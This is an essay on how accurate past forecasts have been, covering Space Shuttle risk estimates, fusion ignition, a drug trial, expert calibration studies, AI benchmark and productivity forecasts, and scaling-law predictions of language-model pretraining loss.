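The Space Shuttle's stated risks can be compared directly with its complete flight record. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have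 launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster, a rate of 1 in 68. This was about 1.5 times the engineers' estimate and nearly 1,500 times the managers'. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

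The managers had better evidence. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. Special care might bring it below 1 in 100, he thought, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but the need to protect a crew doesn't in itself make a rocket safe.

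They also misread the warnings from earlier flights. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster sections, and hot gas had eroded them on several flights, although they were not designed to erode at all. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. The officials also relied on a formula fitted to earlier erosion data. Some of those data points were about twice as high as the fitted curve, so the actual erosion could be twice what the formula predicted.

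Later analysis suggests that the engineers were too optimistic as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports her result for the first flight as 1 in 12, about eight times the engineers' figure. An estimate made after two accidents could exaggerate the hazards that caused them, but this one is consistent with the early record. If every flight had a 1 in 12 risk, the chance of 24 flights without a loss would still be 12%, so the 24 successes before Challenger were weak evidence of safety.

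Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the real risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found from the hazards understood at the time. Two earlier predictions of shuttle risk differed greatly because of the methods used. Weatherwax put the risk at 1 in 35, and Wiggins put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Hamlin found that experience alone barely reduced the shuttle's risk over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, because the change unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the shuttle. In 2003, foam from the tank punctured Columbia's wing, leading to the second loss of a shuttle.

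### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility at the Livermore laboratory uses lasers to compress a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. The goal is ignition, in which fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy, and the reaction spreads. Simulations predicted ignition in the campaign that ended in 2012, but the measured yields fell far short.

Real capsules collapsed less evenly than the simulated ones, and more material from the capsule wall mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The fusion rate rises steeply with temperature and density, so small flaws in the compression could remove most of the expected yield. As with a first rocket flight, the forecast assumed something close to the intended design and left out some of the faults in the object the team tested.

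In December 2022 a shot at the facility released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Livermore scientists had forecast that the shot was more likely than not to reach ignition, using a method that took account of their earlier errors, which they described in *Science* in 2025. They compared a large set of simulations, which included various flaws in the implosion, with measurements from earlier shots. This showed which combinations of flaws could explain the earlier results, including differences between shots meant to be identical. They then applied the same range of flaws to the new design to get a range of possible yields. The forecast probability of ignition was the share of those yields above the ignition threshold.

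Unlike the earlier simulations, which modeled an implosion that went nearly as planned, the newer method predicted what would happen if the new design had the same kinds of trouble as its predecessors. One success is not enough to show that the probability was accurate.

### The first human doses of TGN1412

In a first-in-human trial, researchers choose a starting dose largely from laboratory and animal tests. TGN1412 was an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells through the CD28 receptor. Monkeys had tolerated much larger doses than the one chosen for the first human trial, in London in 2006. Within hours, every volunteer who received the drug had a severe immune reaction and needed intensive care, though all of them survived.

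The researchers had treated the difference between monkeys and humans mainly as a matter of dose, and kept well below the dose that was safe in monkeys. But the monkeys could not show the reaction properly at any dose, so testing more of them would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Later work traced the difference to a group of memory T cells that carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. Regulators later tightened their advice on choosing a first dose.

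Serious harm to healthy volunteers in early trials is rare. The reactions to TGN1412 all followed from the same mistaken assumption about the drug, so the trial counts as one misprediction when calculating a base rate.

### What separates frequent misses from rare ones

Much of the difference between the rocket counts comes from how new the designs were. Experienced developers failed in 28% of the early launches that the FAA examined, but in only 10% of Cross and Vesely's sample, where many of the "new" rockets were variants of old ones. In the 1957 Plumbbob bomb tests, which mixed new designs with proven ones, 24% of predictions were off by more than a factor of 2. The bomb figure isn't directly comparable to the rocket figures, because it counts bombs that greatly exceeded their expected yield as misses, while the rocket figures count only failures. But in both fields, predictions are more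 reliable for a modified version of a proven design than for a design with no predecessor.

Benjamin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the initial risk of three rocket families with the risk from known hazards alone. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were nearly equal for Delta, because it was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches. Many of the unexpected problems had already appeared on Thor, and Delta's engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

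The number of earlier trials matters too, but only if those trials could have revealed the fault. Benjamin and colleagues found that a rocket family's failure probability typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each problem once a flight exposed it. The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss but became hardly any safer, because its managers took the O-ring damage on those flights as reassurance. Animal tests of TGN1412 could not reveal its danger to people because the animals lacked the response that made the drug dangerous.

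Recording errors is therefore less useful than using them to correct the next forecast. The Livermore team used the flaws of earlier shots to predict the result of a new one, and the FAA's method starts from the failures of comparable rockets. NASA's managers had a similar record for solid-fuel rockets but set it aside because they believed the shuttle was different. Developers of a new AI model can also argue that it differs from earlier training runs, but they would need evidence that allowing for the difference makes their forecast more accurate.

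## Experts asked for numbers in advance

Feynman collected estimates of shuttle risk after an accident, from people who had never agreed on a method. Researchers can learn more by asking specialists to write down a number, and ideally a range, before anyone knows the answer. Such studies include every forecast, even the unremarkable ones that turned out right.

### Engineers and physicists

In the mid-1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) loaded a test embankment on soft clay until the ground gave way. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known soil engineers to predict the height at which this would happen and to give a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But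 all seven used the same soil data for the same embankment and could easily have shared a mistake, so the result is closer to one surprising case than to seven.

A later contest gives a better idea of how large the errors can be. In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory put a wind turbine 10 metres across in a NASA wind tunnel, and modelling teams predicted its behaviour without seeing the measurements. Simms and colleagues (2001) reported that in the easiest conditions, with a steady wind from straight ahead and no stalling of the blades, predictions of power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value. Once the blades stalled, they ranged from 30% to 275%. The lowest prediction in the easiest conditions has a factor error of 4, even though wind turbines were not new in 2000.

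Many studies have asked people to give ranges for quantities that could be checked later. Typically, 55–75% of the true values fall outside the 50% ranges and 20–45% fall outside the 98% ranges, when only 2% should. Experts and lay people both give ranges that are too narrow.

Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement, which makes their record easy to check. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 km per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty. He was off by a factor of only 1.00005, so his estimate looks wrong only when the error is compared with that uncertainty.

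Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that such misses were common in the history of physical constants, including measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. They defined a surprise index, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, the index would be about 2%, but the actual figures were well above that. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but can't reveal a fault that affects every reading in the same way, and physicists tended to underestimate such faults.

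Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, looked for the same pattern in measurements of physical quantities, national population projections and US energy projections by comparing them with later values. In all three, large errors were far more common than a normal distribution implies, and an exponential distribution described them better.

His explanation, which he derived in *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models*, is that forecasters misjudge their own uncertainty by an amount that varies from case to case. Suppose the true standard deviation is t times the stated one. If t were always 1, the errors would follow the normal distribution. Shlyakhter let t vary instead, with a spread u, and averaged the resulting distributions. For u of 1 or more, the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations (when x is at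 least 3) is roughly

P = exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

With u = 1, about 10% of errors exceed three stated standard deviations, compared with 0.3% under the normal distribution. About 2% exceed five, compared with 1 in 1.7 million. For the hypothetical developer whose model solved 25 problems after a predicted range of 7 to 14, the chance of a result that high is about 1 in 60 under the formula, compared with less than 1 in 100,000 under the normal distribution.

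Choosing u is difficult because it has to come from a field's past errors, and a field with few scored forecasts can only borrow a value from elsewhere. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which may be wrong for AI.

The most systematic collection of expert ranges comes from Roger Cooke, who developed his method at Delft University of Technology. His early database covered 45 expert panels on practical problems, such as how radioactive material spreads after an accident. Besides the client's questions, nearly every panel answered "seed" questions from its own field whose true values became known afterwards. The experts usually gave 5%, 50% and 95% points, so nine in ten true values should have fallen between the 5% and 95% points.

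In a later set of 33 studies with 320 experts, about 70% did so badly on the seed questions that a well-calibrated person would have had less than a 5% chance of scoring as low. Most panels had at least one member whose ranges were believable, but reputation alone would not have identified that person.

### AI benchmarks and open problems

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid for professional forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, but the result was about 50%, nearly four times the forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%, only about 1.2 times the forecast. Even so, both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Their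 forecasts for two image and video benchmarks were better, with results somewhat in the tails but at values they had considered possible.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* compares his own forecasts from July 2022 with the best scores as of June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Two results can't establish that he is well calibrated, but they show that the first year's error was avoidable.

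The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022 with 169 people, a mix of specialists and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on earlier, mostly geopolitical, questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. The specialists gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%.

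Both groups did worst on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. One such case proves little, but the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and all four happened. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of that. They weren't independent, because underestimating the pace of AI would have made all four forecasts too low.

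The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions its members repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gathered forecasts in August and September from 277 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy research, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

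About a year later, in September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI used AI to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Success in 2026 is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040. However, if the chance were the same every year, that forecast would mean about 6% a year, and most of the experts presumably thought the early years less likely than the later ones.

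Other forecasts were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, had himself put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

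Todd also checked his other panel forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected a lower score, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. That was also well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% a year before the deadline. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports low median forecasts for that benchmark. Three of Todd's five scored forecasts were within his ranges, and the other two were much too low. These are one person's forecasts, and he scored them himself, though he seems to have been strict.

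Some of the newer forecasts were accurate. In an open online survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same respondents underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by about 20 percentage points.

A more recent LEAP question concerned METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters forecast 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by 8 May METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the panel had expected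 over eight months happened before the survey closed.

Todd had predicted 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, the experts' median will be too low by a factor of about 1.8, just inside the threshold for a bad miss. The measurement may also become less certain, because the models are becoming too capable for the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

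### Coding with AI and choosing research ideas

Forecasts of how useful AI will be have erred in the other direction. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

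The tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, not the predicted 0.76, so the forecast was off by a factor of only 1.6. But it had the wrong sign, and anyone who used it to decide whether to buy the tools would have decided wrongly. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, so doing the tasks hadn't corrected their forecast.

The trial covered a small group of developers using the tools of early 2025 on projects they knew very well. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its data as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several AI agents at once,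 which made their time hard to record.

METR has since avoided this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it can't show how much faster either is than working without AI, but it suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

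The prediction most like planning a training run is whether a new research idea will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compares how well human experts and language models can tell which of two competing ideas from published papers performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, were no better than chance on the full test set.

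The human comparison was small, and researchers choosing between ideas at work usually know more about them and can run a pilot experiment first. Published papers also leave out many ideas that failed completely, and those failures might have been easier to predict. Even so, a result near 50% makes it hard to argue that experienced people can tell good ideas from bad ones by reading about them.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas to carry out, some from human experts and some from a language model. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the model's ideas as more novel. After the researchers spent about 100 hours or more on each project, scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones. The original reviewers had responded to qualities in the proposals that the finished projects lacked.

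### The direction of the errors

The table brings together forecasts with a central figure and a result. Where the deadline lies ahead, the factor error can still grow.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters: MATH, mid-2022 | 13% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters: MMLU, mid-2022 | 57% | 68% | 1.2 |
| Online survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
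| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | 2.9 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early | 2.3 |
| LEAP superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | 1.1 |
| METR's developers: time with AI as a share of time without | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| 2022 specialists: price of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | 2.1 |
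| 2022 specialists: CO₂ captured from air, 2024 | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt | 0.02 |

People chose the questions in these rows because they found them interesting, so the share of bad misses among them is not a base rate. The direction of the errors is more informative. Forecasts of benchmark scores were nearly all too low, but the 2022 specialists were far too hopeful about climate technology. Hydrogen cost twice what they expected, and machines captured a sixtieth of the carbon dioxide they expected. These results therefore don't show that experts are generally too cautious about new technology.

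Some AI forecasts have been too high. The developers METR studied were too optimistic about coding tools, and Todd thinks company leaders were a little too optimistic about the pace of progress. He estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. The forecasts that were too low mostly concern how models perform on tests and in mathematics, which is what a developer has to forecast before a training run.

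Todd has a plausible explanation for the recent misses. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so he and many others forecast something between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also overlooked that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so he expected a model at 10% to gain only a few points. Both mistakes make forecasts too low, and a whole panel can make them together.

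Even people who expect fast progress have had to revise their forecasts upwards. One forecaster published predictions in mid-January, and by early March the one for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, some of whom worked on *AI 2027*, said the extent to which AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic was "very unexpected" (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, so the same forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

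### Whether averaging, track records and feedback help

Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that forecasters don't share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. There was weak evidence that the median beat a rule of predicting no change, but it did not beat a rule of extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. This was partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules.

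Taking the median forecast doesn't help when all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction. The median would have been too low for the olympiad and for MATH, and it was too low for the seven embankment engineers if they misread the same soil data. A developer should therefore be wary of treating agreement among its staff as evidence, since they have usually seen the same small experiments.

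Another benefit of combining whole ranges instead of central guesses is that the result includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half the variation in LEAP forecasts. The panel's combined forecast therefore had about twice the variance of a typical member's, and a range about 1.4 times as wide. Someone who consults a single expert sees only part of the uncertainty, even if that expert reports their own uncertainty honestly.

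A good general forecasting record is a limited guide to accuracy in a particular field. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate across the 38 settled questions of the 2022 tournament, but the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes less than half the probability that the specialists did. Superforecasters usually expect little change, which serves them well in geopolitics but may have hurt them on AI.

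Records from the same field are more useful. Cooke gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions, and in his database this usually produced better combined forecasts than weighting everyone equally. Robert Clemen objected that the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. Later tests set the weights on some seed questions and scored the forecasts on others, and most studies still favoured performance weights. A developer could similarly weight researchers by how well they forecast smaller runs, if those runs are similar enough to the large one.

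Weather forecasters are the best-calibrated experts. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early research and found that people were overconfident in most tasks, but that when weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the result the next day. People predicting the results of large training runs get far less practice, because even a leading company completes only a few runs a year, and each differs from the last.

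Markets can be well calibrated too. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million settled prediction-market contracts, with deadlines from hours to years away, and found that the probabilities implied by prices closely matched how often events happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that some very consequential subjects showed systematic bias. An average over a million contracts could also hide large errors on a small subset. Traders can also update their prices until the deadline, which a developer can't do once it has committed to a training run.

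Narrow ranges are common, but a little training may widen them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and too ready to believe that statements were true, but very brief training improved their judgements.

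Changing how the question is asked can also reduce overconfidence. A reader commenting on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) points to several experiments on this and argues that no mathematical correction will work consistently, because the cause is psychological. Winman and colleagues (2004) found that people were less overconfident when they judged the probability of a range someone else had chosen than when they produced their own. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the whole scale into intervals and asked for the probability of each, which made people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. If forecasters of MATH had been required to assign a probability to scores between 40% and 60%, they might have given that range more than a negligible chance, although their central forecast would probably still have been near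 13%.

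## Predicting the pretraining loss of a larger model

Developers rely less on judgement when they forecast pretraining loss, because they can measure it on small models and extend the curve. The simplest scaling law for this purpose has one input, the amount of computation:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, and L(C) is the resulting loss. E is again the part of the loss that scaling can't remove. A sets the size of the gap between L(C) and E, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as C grows.

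The formula follows from the scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, A/Nᵃ and B/Dᵇ, if the developer splits every compute budget between the two to minimize loss. With C = 6ND, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)), so they combine into one term with α = ab/(a+b) and a new value of A.

### Working through an extrapolation

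Suppose a developer makes three small training runs with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.32. The first tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.28, which is 0.7 times as much. Under the formula, every tenfold increase multiplies the gap between the loss and E by 10^(−α), so 10^(−α) = 0.7 and α is 0.155. The gap for the smallest run is 0.40/(1 − 0.7) = 1.33, so E is 3.00 − 1.33 = 1.67.

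The planned run will use 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as the largest small run. The gap at 10²¹ is 0.65, and four more tenfold increases multiply it by 0.7⁴, or 0.24, leaving 0.16. Adding this to 1.67 gives a forecast of 1.82, computed from unrounded values. After the large run, the developer compares the measured loss with this forecast.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. The table shows what happens if the third measurement is off by 0.01 in either direction.

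| Measured loss at 10²¹ | α | E | Forecast at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.31 | 0.140 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 2.32 | 0.155 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| 2.33 | 0.171 | 1.77 | 1.89 |

An error of 0.01 in one small run changes the forecast by about 0.06. Developers fit the curve to many more than three runs, which averages out much of the noise but can't remove an error that all the small runs share.

A miss of 0.06 is a factor error of only 1.03, but on the original curve, a loss of 1.89 takes only about a ninth of the planned computation. If the large run ended at that loss, the developer would have paid for about nine times as much computation as the curve predicted it would need.

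### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. The company fitted a formula of this kind to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

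OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, so a model could not get a low loss just by memorising the test text. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff about a later model, quotes a speaker who called the internal codebase the company's best test of this kind.

This was a real forecast over a very long extrapolation, so it is good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how often it does. OpenAI published the forecast after it had come true, gave no uncertainty range, and kept the model's size and computing budget secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

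The company also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was accurate. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

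Extrapolation would have failed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, in cases where a bad bet won or a good bet lost. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a very low score for GPT-4, but it got nearly every question right.

### The scaling law that made models too large

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide computation between model size and data, and the most influential early advice was wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.73, where C is the computation used in training, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer following this advice with ten times the computation would make the model more than five times larger but use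 less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that model size and data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. The difference between this rule and the 2020 rule grows with the extrapolation. If both rules give the same size for a small model, then with 10,000 times the compute the 2020 rule gives a model about 830 times larger and the 2022 rule gives one 100 times larger, a difference of about a factor of eight.

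DeepMind tested the new rule with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the academic exam MMLU, and Gopher scored 60%. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of only 3%. But if Gopher's size counts as a prediction of the best size for its computing budget, that prediction was badly wrong, because it was four times too large.

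Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model and should fall to a low value by the end of a run. The 2020 team had judged short runs by the losses partway through longer runs, before the learning rate had fallen, which made short runs look worse than they were.

Later work found that other faults in the 2020 study mattered more than the learning-rate schedule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and corrected its faults one at a time. The 2020 team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model but negligible in a large one. They had also given small models too long a warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises, and hadn't tuned the training settings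 separately for each size. With these three corrections, the result closely matched the 2022 rule, even without the careful learning-rate schedule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the discrepancy to a related omission, the 2020 team's failure to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

These faults affected small models most, so they changed the slope of the fitted line, and the resulting error grew with extrapolation to larger models. More small runs with the same settings would have made the line look more certain without making it more accurate.

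In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the 2022 paper's data from a published graph. They found that the paper's stated uncertainty for one set of constants was so small that justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, whereas DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. After their correction, the main advice was still to use about 20 tokens per parameter. But a developer who relied on the stated uncertainty would have given far too narrow a range.

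### OpenAI's loss record and the break in 2026

The largest public record of pretraining loss plots it against time rather than computation. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted a trend to these losses that breaks in February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times faster. That speedup ranges from about four to ten times depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analysis.

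This break does not show that OpenAI mispredicted any single training run. A scaling law predicts the loss from the computation a developer plans to use, but it doesn't predict when the developer will use it. If the developer in the worked example trained every model with 10²³ operations for two years, then moved to 10²⁵ within six months, the loss would stay at 1.99 for two years and then drop by 0.16. The trend over time would break sharply even though the formula had predicted every loss correctly.

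OpenAI's record lists measured losses without the earlier forecasts, so outsiders can't calculate a factor error for any of its models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wrote that he would like to see the same plot with computation on the horizontal axis. That would help show whether the newer models used more computation or got a lower loss from the same amount.

The most detailed explanation of the break starts with delays at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power that was already available. The five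 or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another large run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

This account fits thezvi's observation that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could evidently reach that loss early by spending more on pretraining, so the flat stretch partly reflects the sizes of the models it chose to build. If gw is right, the steep fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, and extending the 2026 trend for several years would be too optimistic.

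The measurement could explain part of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer generally produces fewer tokens from the same text, which raises the average loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should and the years before 2026 would look too flat. This change can't account for the fall in 2026, though, because it happened much earlier. OpenAI has also said that the test text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

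### When the training method changes

Better data or methods could also have caused part of the fall in 2026. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and text collections from different years. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as multiplying computation by 12, and the improvement in model design had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. They suspect that better data matters less for large models, which have more capacity for text of mixed quality.

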